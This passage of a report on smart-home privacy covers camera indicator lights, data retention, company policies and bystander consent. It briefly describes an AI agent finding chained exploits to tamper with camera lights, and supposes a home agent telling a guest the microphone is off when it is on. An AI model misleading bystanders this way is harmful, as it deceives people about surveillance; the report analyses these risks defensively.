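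A component called the Exclave Indicator Controller enforces this. It releases the full feed to the main system only after confirming that the indicator is on and has been visible for long enough. On HomeView, the controller operates an LED directly and makes sure it is bright enough to see. On the iPhone 18 Pro, the indicator is part of the screen, so another exclave checks that the indicator's pixels are bright enough and that the surrounding pixels don't obscure it.

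People had already argued about on-screen indicators in March because the MacBook Neo, a cheaper Apple laptop, has no separate camera light. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* states that even software with full control of the main operating system should be unable to use the camera without lighting the indicator. In Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen*, the developer Guilherme Rambo called the on-screen indicator "almost as secure as the hardware indicator light". The security expert Schneier thought the system was very well designed.

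Many of Schneier's readers were not convinced. One pointed out that a full-screen game could turn the area around the green dot green, and another wondered what would stop malware from painting over the dot just after it appeared. Apple's check on the surrounding pixels, at least as it works on the iPhone 18 Pro, seems to address both objections fairly well. Several readers also objected to the system's complexity and preferred a simple circuit, which software cannot rewire. How serious that objection is depends on how much one trusts Apple's engineering. In the system's favour, the security researcher Vesselin Bontchev observed that it can also cover the microphone, which normally has no light.

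HomeView has a real LED, so disguised pixels aren't a problem there. But when the light is off, the camera may still be scanning for faces, even though the full feed isn't reaching the main system. The nanny has no reason to know this, and after twenty years of laptops with camera lights, she will probably assume the camera is off when the light is. One of Schneier's readers sarcastically suggested a light that never goes off, which would be more accurate for a visitor to a kitchen with ambient sensing. Apple could add a second, dimmer light for ambient mode, so that visitors could see that the camera is working and owners could still see when active use begins.

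### Breaking into an exclave

Twelve days after Apple's post, *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026) published the abstract of a forthcoming talk by the security researcher Stefan Esser at Black Hat, a hacking conference. Esser's team started with one bug in one exclave service, which gave them a foothold on older devices. An AI agent in their test environment then found more bugs, until the team could run their own code on the newest devices too. They combined the bugs to move from one exclave to the next, with the indicator light as their target.

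The severity is hard to judge from an abstract. Esser promises to discuss what it takes "to tinker with the indicator lights", which might mean turning off the light while the camera runs, or something less serious. The abstract also doesn't mention HomeView. Even so, code execution inside exclaves on current devices would contradict a fairly basic assumption of the design.

Apple's strongest technical evidence for that design doesn't prove it secure. According to Mac OTAKARA, Apple formally verified the microkernel, the small core on which the exclaves run, meaning it proved mathematically that the core's code does what its specification requires. That proof doesn't rule out bugs in the services that run on top of the core, and Esser's team got in through one of those services. The memory protection has a similar limit. It keeps the main operating system out of the exclaves, but it doesn't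 stop an attacker whose code already runs inside one.

Exclaves are still useful. An intruder who takes over the operating system on an ordinary device can use the camera, but on a device with exclaves the intruder also has to break a second, much smaller system. Until recently, only a few specialists could have tried. The agent in Esser's abstract should probably worry Apple most, because bug-finding that once took rare skill is getting easier.

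In most homes, an attacker could get in more easily with the owner's password. The people who took over Ecovacs vacuums and Ring cameras mostly used real passwords. If a display lets its owner look through the camera from a phone, anyone with the owner's password could do the same by opening the app. A well-protected indicator would still come on, so the nanny could at least notice it and close the shutter.

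### Peekaboo, a filter that outsiders can read

Outsiders have had to work out much of how exclaves function. Apple revealed part of this when it released source code for its kernel, according to commentary quoted in Tsai's *Apple Exclaves*. *Modern iOS Security Features* (Steffin and Classen, 2025) examined exclaves more than a year before Apple's post. A household, or even a consumer organisation, can't easily check which signals cross the boundary on a particular device.

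Peekaboo, a research design that Haojian Jin and colleagues presented in 2022, makes that boundary readable. A hub in the home sits between the devices and the internet and reduces the data before any of it goes to an outside server. To get data, a developer has to write a manifest, a short file that declares what the app collects, in how much detail, under what conditions and where the data goes. The hub follows the manifest by chaining together steps from a small, fixed set of built-in processing steps.

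A parcel app for the invented household could have a manifest with three steps: take a frame from the doorbell when something moves, look for a package, and send "yes" or "no" to the app's server. The app's developer supplies no code for these steps, so they can't hide an extra step that uploads the picture. Anyone who reads the manifest can see that no picture leaves the house. If a later version sends the whole frame, the change appears in the manifest, where an auditor can spot it without reverse-engineering the app.

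This applies least privilege to the data itself and, unlike Apple's design, would work across brands. Its weaknesses are mostly practical. A camera that connects straight to its maker's cloud bypasses the hub, and camera makers have little reason to give up that connection. The hub also handles everyone's raw data, which makes it an attractive target, so it would be safer with something like exclaves inside it. Finally, an app's manifest can openly request all the video, and in this household the person who would have to refuse is a parent who wants the app to work.

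The scheme suits an agent less well than an ordinary app. A parcel app asks the same question every day, but parents may ask an agent something new every hour, and the developer can't write a manifest for every question in advance. The hub could offer the agent a few approved pipelines, such as "is there a package?" and "is the hob on?", and refuse any other question. That would bring back some of the rigidity of the old voice assistants, but this rigidity is arguably appropriate for a camera in somebody's workplace.

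### A camera that describes without showing

Apple is reportedly working on a home security camera that would give its owner only derived signals. *Apple Planning AI Home Security Camera and Service for 2027* (MacRumors, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in September that the camera would use AI in place of video footage. Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman gave more details in October. According to 李 (2026), in *苹果，正研发不“录像”的摄像头*, the device is code-named J450 and looks like an oversized lipstick. It takes pictures at a low frame rate, uses face recognition to identify which family member has entered or left, recognises pets, and sends its owner only text descriptions.

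The camera may use an image sensor that does the recognition on its own chip, so the image never leaves the sensor. Sony already sells such sensors. But it isn't known whether the J450 would do all its processing on the device, which is the most important thing to find out about it. If the pictures go to a server first, the server has access to them even though the owner doesn't.

Apple already has milder versions of the same idea. Its home camera service has a mode that detects activity without streaming or recording, and its new software writes descriptions of recorded clips, though the owner can still play the original video. The descriptions require an expensive iCloud+ plan (Chawake, 2026, *Apple Intelligence Home camera features need pricey iCloud+ plans*).

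Much of the harm in the Ring and Roomba cases could not have happened if there had been no pictures to watch or copy. AppleInsider's *Apple's home camera will tell you who's home without showing video footage* (2026) makes the same point about hackers. The drawback is that after a burglary, the owner has only a sentence of text to give the police and the insurer, who want footage. Some owners will reasonably find that unacceptable in a security camera.

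The camera may not be mainly for security, however. According to 9to5Mac, Gurman has also reported that Apple expects people to place several around the home for automation, such as turning off the lights when someone leaves a room or playing the music a particular person likes. A household that would never put a video camera in a bedroom might accept one that outputs only text, and could end up with more sensors in more rooms, even though each reveals less.

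### What one description can reveal

Suppose that the parents put such a camera in the kitchen, and one Tuesday it writes:

> 13:05. A woman in a green cardigan takes a pen from the fridge and injects her stomach. She then argues on the phone and cries.

This contains no face, voice or name, but the nanny is the only adult in the house at 13:05 on a Tuesday, so the parents know who it was. They also learn that she injects medicine, which could mean diabetes, fertility treatment or a weight-loss drug. An employer might treat her differently for any of these, even if the guess is wrong. The parents also know that she had a quarrel and that it upset her, although the camera sent none of the words.

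Video would have revealed all of this and more, but it is harder to search. 36Kr compares the planned camera to frosted glass in a bathroom door, through which people can still make out a shape. The comparison fits a blurred image, but it understates how revealing a written description can be, because a description can single out the one detail a person would most want to hide.

A description can also be wrong, and without video the person it describes has no footage to disprove it. If the camera reports that a nanny pushed a child she was actually catching, the parents may believe the device they paid for over her. So it isn't obvious that bystanders should always prefer a camera that keeps no pictures. A short clip that neither the parents nor the nanny could open alone would protect her better in a dispute, but it would have to be stored somewhere.

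The household's permission table already bars the agent from receiving written descriptions from the doorbell, and the case for barring them in the kitchen is stronger. Using a fixed list of labels for each task instead avoids most of the problem. An agent that turns off the lights needs "room empty", and one that watches for a fire needs "smoke" or "hob on, nobody here". Neither needs a description of a person. Both tasks require only the latest label, as with the thermostat's readings.

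### Why local processing isn't consent

A parent might reassure the nanny that the kitchen camera is fine because everything stays in the house. If that is true, no contractor on another continent will see her, and no stranger can get her picture from a server like DJI's. But the reassurance covers only where her data goes, and she may have wanted a say in whether there was any data at all. The display analyses her face whether or not anyone has asked her, even if every exclave works perfectly.

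The reassurance also works only if her main worry is the company. It may be, but Apple doesn't decide her hours or write her references. Her employers are the people most likely to act on what the camera detects, and they receive its output even when the data never leaves their home.

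## How long to keep recordings and who may see them

If a stranger gets into the household's doorbell account, the damage depends mostly on how much the account holds. That depends on the retention period, which is the time between making a recording, transcript, template or memory and deleting it.

Owners tend to think of the clip as the one thing to delete. But a single visit by the nanny can leave seven kinds of record, often in different places:

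- The raw recording, whether a short clip or part of a continuous video.
- A transcript of anything she said to the kitchen display, which can outlast the sound.
- Labels and written descriptions, including alerts already on the parents' phones and the evening digest.
- A faceprint. Nest's retention statement for its older accounts lists the face library separately from video history.
- Facts the agent has stored in its memory.
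- Backups on the company's servers, and any copies the owner has downloaded.
- Copies that the company has set aside for human reviewers or for training its models.

Downloaded copies of recordings are easy to forget. *Google Is Shutting Down The Nest App* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Google is closing its old Nest app and that some saved data won't move to the Google Home app automatically. Owners who download their videos before the app closes will have files on a laptop that Google's automatic deletion won't remove.

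### Why an inference can outlive the clip

Suppose the doorbell records the nanny arriving at 8:40 on four Mondays, and an agent with too much access stores the fact "childcare starts late on Mondays". The nanny objects, and the parents delete all four clips. The stored fact remains because it is a separate record with no link to the clips. Searching the agent's memory for the nanny's name wouldn't find it, because the record doesn't name her.

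Deleting the clips may even have made things worse for her, because they might have shown that she reached the porch at 8:30 and spent ten minutes getting a pushchair through the door.

An agent could avoid keeping facts longer than the clips they came from by noting the source clips for each fact and deleting the fact when any of those clips expires. This would also delete some useful facts, such as when the post usually arrives, unless the agent worked them out again from the remaining clips. A sensible minimum is to keep no statement about a person longer than the recording that could disprove it.

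Deleting a clip from a company's training data doesn't change a model already trained on it. To remove the clip's influence reliably, the company generally has to retrain the model without it. That is why the order against Ring covered algorithms as well as videos.

Turning a feature off is also different from deleting what it produced. Google promises in its privacy hub for home devices to stop collecting and generating data from a Gemini for Home feature after the owner turns that feature off. That promise covers only future data, so an owner who wants last month's descriptions gone shouldn't assume that turning the feature off removes them.

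### Clips per day times days kept

The number of clips in store is easy to calculate:

clips in store = clips per day × days kept

If the doorbell makes 40 clips a day and keeps each for 180 days, it will eventually hold 7,200 clips. It will hold 2,400 if it keeps them for 60 days and 120 if it keeps them for three, reaching each total after one full retention period. The mask over the neighbour's path also lowers these totals because it reduces the number of clips made each day.

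The nanny works about 77 days in a 180-day retention period. If the camera records her arriving and leaving each day, the system will hold at least 154 clips of her, enough to reconstruct her hours for half a year. With a three-day retention period, it would never hold more than about six.

A short retention period protects people much less against an intruder who keeps access. In at least 20 of the Ring account attacks, intruders kept their access for more than a month. Over 30 days, such an intruder could see the stored clips plus 1,200 new ones, for a total of 8,400 clips with the 180-day period and 1,320 with the three-day period. The shorter period therefore reduces the exposure about sixfold instead of sixtyfold.

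The same formula works for text, but descriptions need an expiry date more than video does, because a year of them takes up so little space that nobody needs to delete them to make room.

### What the companies keep by default

| Company and data | Default or limit | What the owner can change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alexa voice recordings | Until the customer deletes them | Choose a shorter period, or save none |
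| Amazon, Ring video | Up to 180 days with a subscription | Choose a shorter period |
| Google, transcripts of Gemini for Home requests | 18 months | Choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion; with history off, up to 24 hours |
| Google, sound of those requests | Not saved | Opt in to saving it |
| Google, camera clips | 3 or 6 hours free, depending on the camera; up to 30 or 60 days with a subscription | Change plan, or delete by hand |
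| Apple, home camera clips | 10 days | Delete by hand |
| Apple, sound of Siri requests | Not saved | Opt in to saving it |

How long Google keeps camera video depends on the owner's subscription plan, not on how long anyone needs the video. According to Google's *Learn about event and 24/7 video history*, the Advanced plan keeps event clips for up to 60 days and, on suitable cameras, continuous video for up to 10 days. That is also the plan with written descriptions, so an owner who wants them also gets the longest video history.

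For spoken requests, the main setting is Home History. While it is on, Google uses the activity to improve its services, including by training its AI models, according to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. Google treats a person whose voice the device doesn't recognise as a guest. It doesn't train its models on a guest's recordings or transcripts, but it stores the transcripts "temporarily" and doesn't say for how many days. Guests have no Home History page where they can read or delete them.

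The nanny can enrol her voice with her own Google account, which lets her see and delete her requests, but by default Google will keep them for 18 months and train on them. If she stays a guest, Google promises to do less with her words, but she can't check whether it does. She is probably better off as a guest unless she uses the display a lot.

Amazon used to let some customers process Alexa requests on the device. Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option* (2025) reported that in March 2025 Amazon emailed these customers that the setting, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", would end on 28 March because its new AI features rely on its cloud servers. Few people were using the setting. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reported that it had worked only on three Echo models, in the United States and in English.

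Amazon replied that customers could still choose not to save their recordings. This does offer protection, but it differs from keeping recordings in the home, because a recording sent to Amazon could leak from a server before Amazon discards it. Choosing not to save recordings also disables Alexa's personalisation features, according to The Conversation (2025), so a household that wants the speaker to identify who is talking has to let Amazon keep them.

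### The Alexa case on children's recordings

In May 2023 the US Justice Department, acting on behalf of the FTC, accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and of not properly deleting them when parents asked. It brought the case under the federal law on children's online privacy and the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC (2023), a privacy advocacy group.

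The allegation about deletion is the most useful one for designers of home agents. According to the FTC, when users asked Amazon to delete files, it removed them from some databases but kept them in others, where it could still use them. The files it kept included transcripts of children's speech. A parent who pressed "delete" and saw the recording disappear had no way of knowing this.

Amazon paid a $25 million civil penalty, and a court entered the order that July. The order requires Amazon to delete any child's profile unused for 18 months unless a parent asks to keep it, KTTN reported. It also bans Amazon from misrepresenting how it keeps and deletes voice and location data. Amazon must delete such data on request and stop using the deleted data for its algorithms. Amazon said it had designed its children's service to comply with the law and had worked with the FTC before expanding it,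 according to ZDNET.

The rule about inactive profiles protects only children who have profiles. The four-year-old in the invented household doesn't have one and talks to whatever device is on the counter. Her songs and questions are probably filed as a guest's or a parent's, so the rule wouldn't apply to them.

### Footage that should have been gone

Authorities say that someone took Nancy Guthrie, the mother of the television presenter Savannah Guthrie, from her home near Tucson, Arizona, early on 1 February 2026. She had a Nest doorbell but reportedly no subscription. The county sheriff first said that the doorbell disconnected just before 2 a.m., that its software detected movement minutes later, and that no footage survived (Fortune, 2026). But on 10 February the FBI released video from the doorbell showing a masked person at her door.

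FBI Director Kash Patel said investigators had recovered the footage from "residual data located in backend systems". Google hasn't explained how. It told CBS News only that it was helping with the investigation and couldn't share details while that continued. Patel gave a fuller account in July, reported in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Nancy Guthrie video may have been erased*. He said the footage had been in a cache (temporary storage) and was close to deletion when Google and the FBI found it.

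Outside experts offered two explanations in CBS News' *Cybersecurity experts explain how surveillance footage of Nancy Guthrie's home was recovered*. Alex Stamos described "lazy deletion", in which a system marks a file for deletion and hides it from the user but may not remove it for days. Even after that, the data stays on the disk until the system needs the space. Patrick Jackson speculated that Google's servers might keep video for longer when a camera reports tampering, a feature Google has never described. Stamos's explanation fits Patel's account better, and lazy deletion is ordinary practice in large storage systems.

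On a free plan, the clip should have disappeared from the app within three to six hours. Yet the FBI says local police didn't ask for its help for four days, so the data apparently lasted at least 16 times as long as the six-hour maximum. FOX 10 Phoenix also relays a report that the same camera had caught a masked man about three weeks earlier, and that one still from that visit is public. If so, at least one image outlasted the limit by weeks.

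The hours on Google's page are therefore best understood as the time after which the *owner* loses access. The company, and anyone who can compel or persuade it, may have access for longer. Nest is fairly open about a similar delay when someone closes an account. According to its statement, it deletes video "within a few days", most other data within a few months and some data later still. For every kind of recording, companies should publish both when it disappears from the app and when nobody can recover it.

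The case is also a strong argument against deleting everything quickly. If Google had erased the clip on time, investigators would have had no picture of the person at the door. Patel said agents might have recovered more evidence if the FBI had joined the case sooner, according to FOX 10 Phoenix. Morgan Wright, who runs an American centre for unsolved cases, infers that other video existed and was deleted, although nobody can now check. But relying on hidden, leftover data is a poor way to keep evidence, because Guthrie's family couldn't look at the clip, investigators at first believed it didn't exist, and it survived partly by luck.

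### Police, reviewers and remote operators

Police can get home video by asking the owner, by serving a legal demand on the company, or, in an emergency, by asking the company without a warrant. 9to5Google (2022) reported in July that Amazon had met 11 emergency requests so far that year. Google reserved the right to do the same but said it had never done so for camera footage. Apple, Arlo, Wyze and Eufy said they would require a warrant. These policies are four years old, so a buyer should check the current one before choosing a camera.

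Nest says that it narrows demands for data that it considers too broad, and that it notifies users when appropriate unless the law or a court forbids it. The user is the account holder, so if the police obtained a week of the household's doorbell video, the parents might get an email, but the nanny and the couriers would not. Only the parents could tell them, because a camera maker often doesn't know who they are.

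Human reviewers may read and annotate people's interactions with Gemini for Home, but according to Google's disclosure, they don't get video, audio or personally identifiable information unless the user separately agrees to share it. That agreement would come from the owner, as it did with Ring's staff and the Roomba test pictures.

Reviewed material can also have its own retention schedule. For the Gemini app, a different product from Gemini for Home, Google (2025) said that it kept conversations seen by reviewers for up to three years. Deleting the user's history didn't delete these conversations, because Google stored them separately from the user's account.

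A remote robot operator can see the home live and move things in it. When the robotics company 1X opened orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it offered owners remote help with chores the robot hadn't learned. During a booked session, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and controls its body. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal that the company needed data from customers' homes to improve the robot. 1X said that operators could connect only with the owner's approval, that owners could mark areas as off limits, and that software could blur people.

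Those are good controls, and blurring is the most important one for bystanders because it works even for people the owner has forgotten about. But only the owner approves sessions. If the parents booked one for a Tuesday morning, the nanny would share the kitchen with a robot strong enough to carry laundry, controlled by a stranger she couldn't see. The household should book sessions only for times when nobody else is in, or when everyone present has agreed. It should also ask whether 1X keeps the session's video for training and, if so, for how long.

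The last group, and the easiest to overlook, is other people in the home. According to its disclosure, Google limits written camera descriptions to adult administrators, but household members with an enrolled voice can search and view video history on smart displays, subject to the subscription. A visiting grandparent whose voice someone enrolled for a music account might therefore be able to ask the kitchen display who came to the door.

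### Search Party

Secondary use means using recorded data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Ring advertised an appealing example during the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026. Its Search Party feature lets someone upload a photo of a lost dog, then scans footage from participating homes for a match (Gioino, 2026).

Many viewers imagined the same search with a photo of a person instead of the dog. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the system could easily be abused. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Amazon to object to Ring's "constant monitoring", according to WRTV's *Ring and Flock cancel camera partnership amid outcry over Super Bowl camera*.

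Four days after the advertisement, Ring cancelled a separate plan to connect its Community Requests service to Flock Safety, a company that sells networks of number-plate cameras to police. Police use Community Requests to ask Ring owners for video. In a statement quoted in iHeart's *Amazon's Ring Cancels Partnership Amid Backlash From Super Bowl Ad* (2026), Ring said the integration would have needed far more time and resources than expected and had never launched. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the two services had never shared any videos.

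After the backlash, Ring ended a police project that had no part in the advertisement but kept Search Party, the dog search. Ring didn't give privacy as its reason for ending the project. It told The Verge that Search Party can't process human biometrics, meaning measurements of faces and other bodily features.

That reply addresses the fear that someone is already using this feature to search for people, but it doesn't fully address the critics' worry about what comes next. Once thousands of private cameras can respond to one search, the company needs only different recognition software to look for something else, and Ring already sells face recognition as a separate feature. Still, plenty of technology could be put to a worse use, and a lost dog is a real problem, so the fair test is whether Ring would have to ask permission again before changing the target.

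Consent to the current use is a little doubtful. WRTV describes the participating cameras as "opted-in", but BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott* explains how to disable the feature for each camera, which suggests that at least some owners had it switched on without choosing it. The people walking past those cameras had no choice. If the permission stated a purpose, such as "to announce deliveries", a neighbourhood search would need a new permission from the owner. A three-day retention period would also limit any search of stored video to three days, whatever its purpose.

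### Retention periods for the household

The table sets a period for each kind of data in the invented household, along with what the household gives up.

| Data | Keep for | What the household loses |
|---|---|---|
| Doorbell clips | Three days; during a holiday, until three days after the family returns | Evidence of a theft that nobody notices for a week |
| Kitchen video and background sound | Never stored | Evidence after an accident, including evidence that could clear the nanny |
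| Picture of the hob | One hour | Later proof that the hob was off |
| Sound of spoken requests | Not saved | Some personalisation, and a way to check what the display misheard |
| Transcripts of spoken requests | 24 hours | A searchable history of requests |
| Written descriptions of people | Never made; if the product makes them anyway, no longer than the clip | Searching video in ordinary words |
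| Labels behind the delivery and return alerts | Until the end of the day | Patterns, such as the usual delivery time |
| Faceprints | The parents' only, until they turn recognition off | Alerts that name a visitor |
| Agent memories | 90 days, then a parent confirms them again; none about the nanny unless she agrees | Some convenience, since the agent asks again which days the parents are at the office |
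| Lock log | 30 days | A record of who came in six weeks ago |
| Vacuum's floor plan | Until the vacuum leaves the house; no pictures | Pictures of whatever it got stuck on |
| Thermostat's motion reading | Until the next reading | A long-term view of when the heating runs for nobody |
| Backups | 30 days after deletion, if the company will promise it | Recovery of a clip that someone deleted by mistake |
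| Copies for training | None | A very small contribution to better recognition |

Keeping recordings for three days is a judgement call. It covers a parcel that goes missing on Friday and that nobody asks about until Monday. The holiday exception covers the time when a burglary is most likely to go unnoticed, and it has little effect on bystanders because the nanny isn't working and the house is otherwise empty.

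The rule in the kitchen row has the biggest drawback. If the child falls off a chair at noon on a Tuesday, there will be no video, and the parents and the nanny will have only the nanny's account to rely on. Some parents would find that unacceptable, and some nannies might prefer a recording too. But keeping one would mean filming 27 hours of the nanny's work every week in case something happens. If everyone wants a recording, they should agree in writing on a short retention period and on who can open the file.

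The nanny may want to keep the lock log for longer than her employers do. It shows when her code was used, which could settle an argument about unpaid hours. She should be able to download her own entries before they expire.

If recordings are deleted after a short period, there also needs to be a way to keep particular clips longer. If the doorbell records a theft or a fall on the step, a parent should be able to hold that clip for 30 days, or for as long as the police or an insurer needs it. The system should tell the nanny if she is in the clip. She should also be able to ask for a hold, and the parents should agree in advance to grant it, because she has no control over the account.

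The household may not find a product whose settings match the table. Ring's video settings include a three-day period, but Google's plans offer nothing between a few hours and 30 days, so a parent with a Google doorbell would have to delete clips by hand twice a week. Hardly anyone will keep that up. If the parent can manage without the evidence, the free plan's few hours would protect the nanny and the neighbour better than a subscription that relies on the parent to delete clips.

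## What bystanders want, and how to ask them

The parents chose every rule in the household's tables, including the mask over the neighbour's path and the three-day limit on keeping doorbell clips. Both of these rules protect the neighbour, but nobody asked her whether they were enough. Researchers have asked people in her position what they want, and asked owners how far they would go to provide it.

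### Who worries, and about what

*Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes* (Saqib, He and colleagues, 2025) reviews 63 papers published up to August 2024, most based on interviews, surveys or focus groups. It sorts bystanders by their relationship to the home. Some are visitors, such as guests, short-term tenants, couriers and domestic workers. Others, including children, housemates and people with an abusive partner, live there but don't control the devices. Neighbours and passers-by may have no dealings with the household.

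Almost every study found that bystanders were concerned, whether or not they thought they had a right to privacy in someone else's home. They worried that nobody would tell them about a device, that they couldn't find out what it recorded, and that they had no real chance to refuse. They also feared that the owner would use recordings to spy on them or treat them unfairly. Friends and relatives tended to trust the owner more than tenants and employees did, but could still distrust the manufacturer.

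The research has some large gaps. Of the 39 studies that named their participants' countries, 29 recruited only in the Global North, and 17 of those only in the United States. Few studies followed real households using the protections already on sale. The review found no study that asked bystanders about automated rules, such as one that writes a journal entry whenever a named person comes home. Of everything the review covers, those rules are the most like a home agent, so applying its findings to agents takes some guesswork.

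### Guests with a vague unease, and owners who want a reason

For *I would have to evaluate their objections*, Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) held five focus groups with 21 people and then surveyed 386 American adults, who roughly matched the population by age, gender and race. Of those surveyed, 91% had encountered somebody else's smart-home device, most often at the home of a friend or relative.

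Participants weighed privacy against usefulness for various devices and places, and disliked the device in only 20% of their answers. Cameras and voice assistants raised concern in a quarter to just over a third of answers, compared with 11% for appliances. Many answers were about situations the participants had only imagined, and people who had encountered the device in that setting tended to like it more. They may have got used to it, or people who disliked it may have stayed away.

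Participants also imagined that someone else's device was making them uncomfortable, and rated what a solution should offer. Being told what nearby devices collect was very important to 73%, and so was a chance to avoid the collection. Only 23% gave the same weight to following social conventions, but people were much more polite in practice. In optional written answers, 33 participants described unplugging, muting or covering a device in their own home, but only six described doing so at a friend's or relative's, and only six described talking to the other person about it.

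The survey then asked whether participants would turn off or move their own devices if these made someone uncomfortable:

| Who is uncomfortable | Yes | No | It depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone they live with | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| A visiting friend or relative | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| Someone working at the home, such as a courier or babysitter | 36% | 52% | 12% |
| A neighbour | 29% | 55% | 16% |

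Owners are least willing to help the people who have the least choice about being there. A neighbour, for example, can't move house as easily as a friend can decline a dinner invitation. The question about workers grouped couriers with babysitters, so the answers don't show whether owners would do more for a babysitter they know.

Of those who answered "it depends", 37 wanted to judge the reason for a bystander's discomfort. One would consider turning devices off for a cultural objection, but not for a cousin who was "paranoid about big brother listening in". But bystanders in the focus groups mostly described a general unease rather than a specific reason. One person also feared that raising a privacy concern makes you look suspicious.

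Owners have a fair argument for asking guests to explain a privacy request. It's their home, and knowing the reason may lead to a simpler fix, such as turning a camera towards the wall. But the guest may want to keep the reason private, for instance if she is hiding from a former partner. A sensible rule is that guests never need to give a reason for a request that barely inconveniences the owner, like closing a shutter. For anything more disruptive, the owner can ask what would help instead of asking why.

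### One person, several roles

Asking someone once may not be enough, because their relationship to a camera changes. *Addressing Adjacent Actor Privacy* (Pierce, Weizenegger and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "adjacent actor" for anyone near a smart camera other than its main user. A courier who stands in front of a doorbell camera knowing that the owner can see him is in some sense using it. A neighbour who walks through the camera's view becomes a target of surveillance if the owner starts watching her. Even the owner can become a target if a spouse uses the camera to spy.

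In the invented household, the nanny is a bystander to the kitchen display, but when the doorbell rings she can look at the courier through the doorbell camera. The neighbour is a passer-by on her own path and a guest when she comes in for coffee. Even if she has accepted the doorbell, the parents can't infer that she accepts a microphone on the kitchen counter. A single "guest" label on her profile wouldn't record this difference, so the agent's rules should depend on where she is and what the device is doing.

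### What companies offer bystanders

Saqib and colleagues also reviewed major manufacturers' products using the companies' web pages. The products offered camera shutters, microphone switches, masks that hide part of the camera's view, and automatic deletion. They found no product that tells visitors which devices are in a house or helps a visitor and an owner negotiate. The owner has to set up most of the existing features.

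Privacy policies mostly make the owner responsible for protecting bystanders. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) graded the English-language policies of 20 leading doorbell and camera brands on six points. All 20 did well on the four points that mainly concern owners, such as what data the company collects and how the owner can control it. Eleven policies clearly acknowledged that the brand's products may record other people, five did so partly, and four did not.

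None of the 20 fully met the last test, whether the policy gives bystanders practical notice and a way to object. Eight met it partly and 12 not at all. A partial pass could mean very little. Google Nest got one for telling owners that they may need to put up a notice or obtain consent, although its policy describes no mechanism for either. SimpliSafe makes the owner "solely responsible" for lawful recording. EZVIZ has owners guarantee that other people have approved any information the owner submits about them.

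A product can do more than its policy describes. Ring got only a partial pass, for example, yet its cameras offer masks, and its indoor camera has a cover that anyone in the room can see. For *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore tried out the apps as well as reading the policies. They examined 49 apps from companies in mainland China, 36 of which could operate cameras and 27 of which could control door locks.

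Nineteen of the policies described sharing with other users, usually members of the household. None of the 49 apps had provisions for visitors or neighbours, and none gave bystanders notice, a way to consent or a way to delete their own data. Two apps had a guest mode, but it was for people who wanted to try the app without an account. A policy of average length would have taken a visitor about an hour to read.

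The township version of one of these apps stored video from residents' cameras indefinitely on servers run jointly with local governments. It prohibited deletion without official approval, so an owner who promised to delete a visitor's clip could not have done so without it.

### Ways to tell people and let them refuse

A household that wants to do better has to combine methods, some of which exist only as prototypes. The table shows what each method requires of the bystander and what happens if the bystander says no.

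| Method | What the bystander must know and do | What a refusal changes | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign or indicator light | Notice it, understand it, and leave or keep quiet | Nothing, unless they leave | Lights are on sale, and studies report confusion about them |
| Spoken notice | Hear it, understand the language and speak up | Whatever the host agrees to | Mostly opinions on proposed designs |
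| Guest mode | Know that it exists and ask for it | What the account saves; often not what the device senses | On sale, with little study of real use |
| Switch at the door or lid on the camera | Find it and feel free to use it | The sensor stops, unless the owner can restart it remotely | Prototypes; 11 people judged one lid design |
| Ignoring or blurring people who aren't enrolled | Nothing | No refusal needed | Prototypes, some of them for smart glasses |
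| Signal from a phone, tag or hand | Know that the camera accepts signals, and send one | Blurs the face, on cameras that cooperate | A prototype on one phone, with a small user study |
| Deletion on request | Know about the recording, whom to ask and when they were there | Removes what the owner can find and delete | Not available to bystanders in any of the 49 Chinese apps |

A sign at the gate can warn people before the camera records them, whereas anyone close enough to see an indicator light is probably already in the picture. Lights are also easy to misunderstand. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a study in which people who wore camera glasses said others had trouble noticing or interpreting the recording light, so the wearers had to explain it. With home devices, people confuse "off" with "standby". Some participants in the study by Pierce and colleagues didn't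 believe the lights at all, and one had heard of an installer who could tamper with them.

Spoken notice helps people who can't see a light or are facing the other way. In a focus group held by Cobb and colleagues, one participant drew a speaker announcing "You may be getting recorded." Frequent announcements would annoy people or put them on edge, so it is usually better for the host to tell guests when they arrive. Researchers have also suggested that smart speakers should answer questions about their own privacy features. An agent could do this well if ordinary software supplied the answer from the actual settings. Otherwise the model might give a plausible but false answer, such as telling a guest that the microphone is off when it is on.

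Google's Assistant speakers have a guest mode that anyone can start by voice. The speaker then stops saving requests to the owner's account, though the feature isn't available in every language or country. This suits a guest who wants to ask for a song, but it doesn't affect cameras. An agent's guest mode should also close off the indoor cameras and stop the agent from remembering anything about the visit.

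Pierce and colleagues designed a more generous version called Guest Access. The owner can show a guest where each camera is and whether it is on, let the guest turn some of them off, and hide the guest's face and voice in the owner's app. But the owner can undo the hiding, so the guest's refusal lasts only as long as the owner respects it. In one of the designers' scenarios, a host unmasks a video to prove that a tenant broke the house rules.

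A physical control is easier to trust. One of the focus groups drew a red switch by the front door that would turn off every device in the house. Another research team built PriKey, a handheld gadget that shows a visitor which sensors are in a room and can disable them. Somebody has to carry it, though, and visitors may feel rude changing the settings on someone else's devices.

Closed Mode, another design by Pierce and colleagues, covers the camera's lens with a motorised lid when somebody taps the rim. The designers showed drawings and descriptions to 11 people, including a pet sitter and someone whose flatmate owned the cameras. All 11 considered the lid a reliable sign that the camera couldn't see, although some worried more about sound, which the lid doesn't block. The owner can reopen the lid from a phone, but a person in the room would see it move and could hear a tone.

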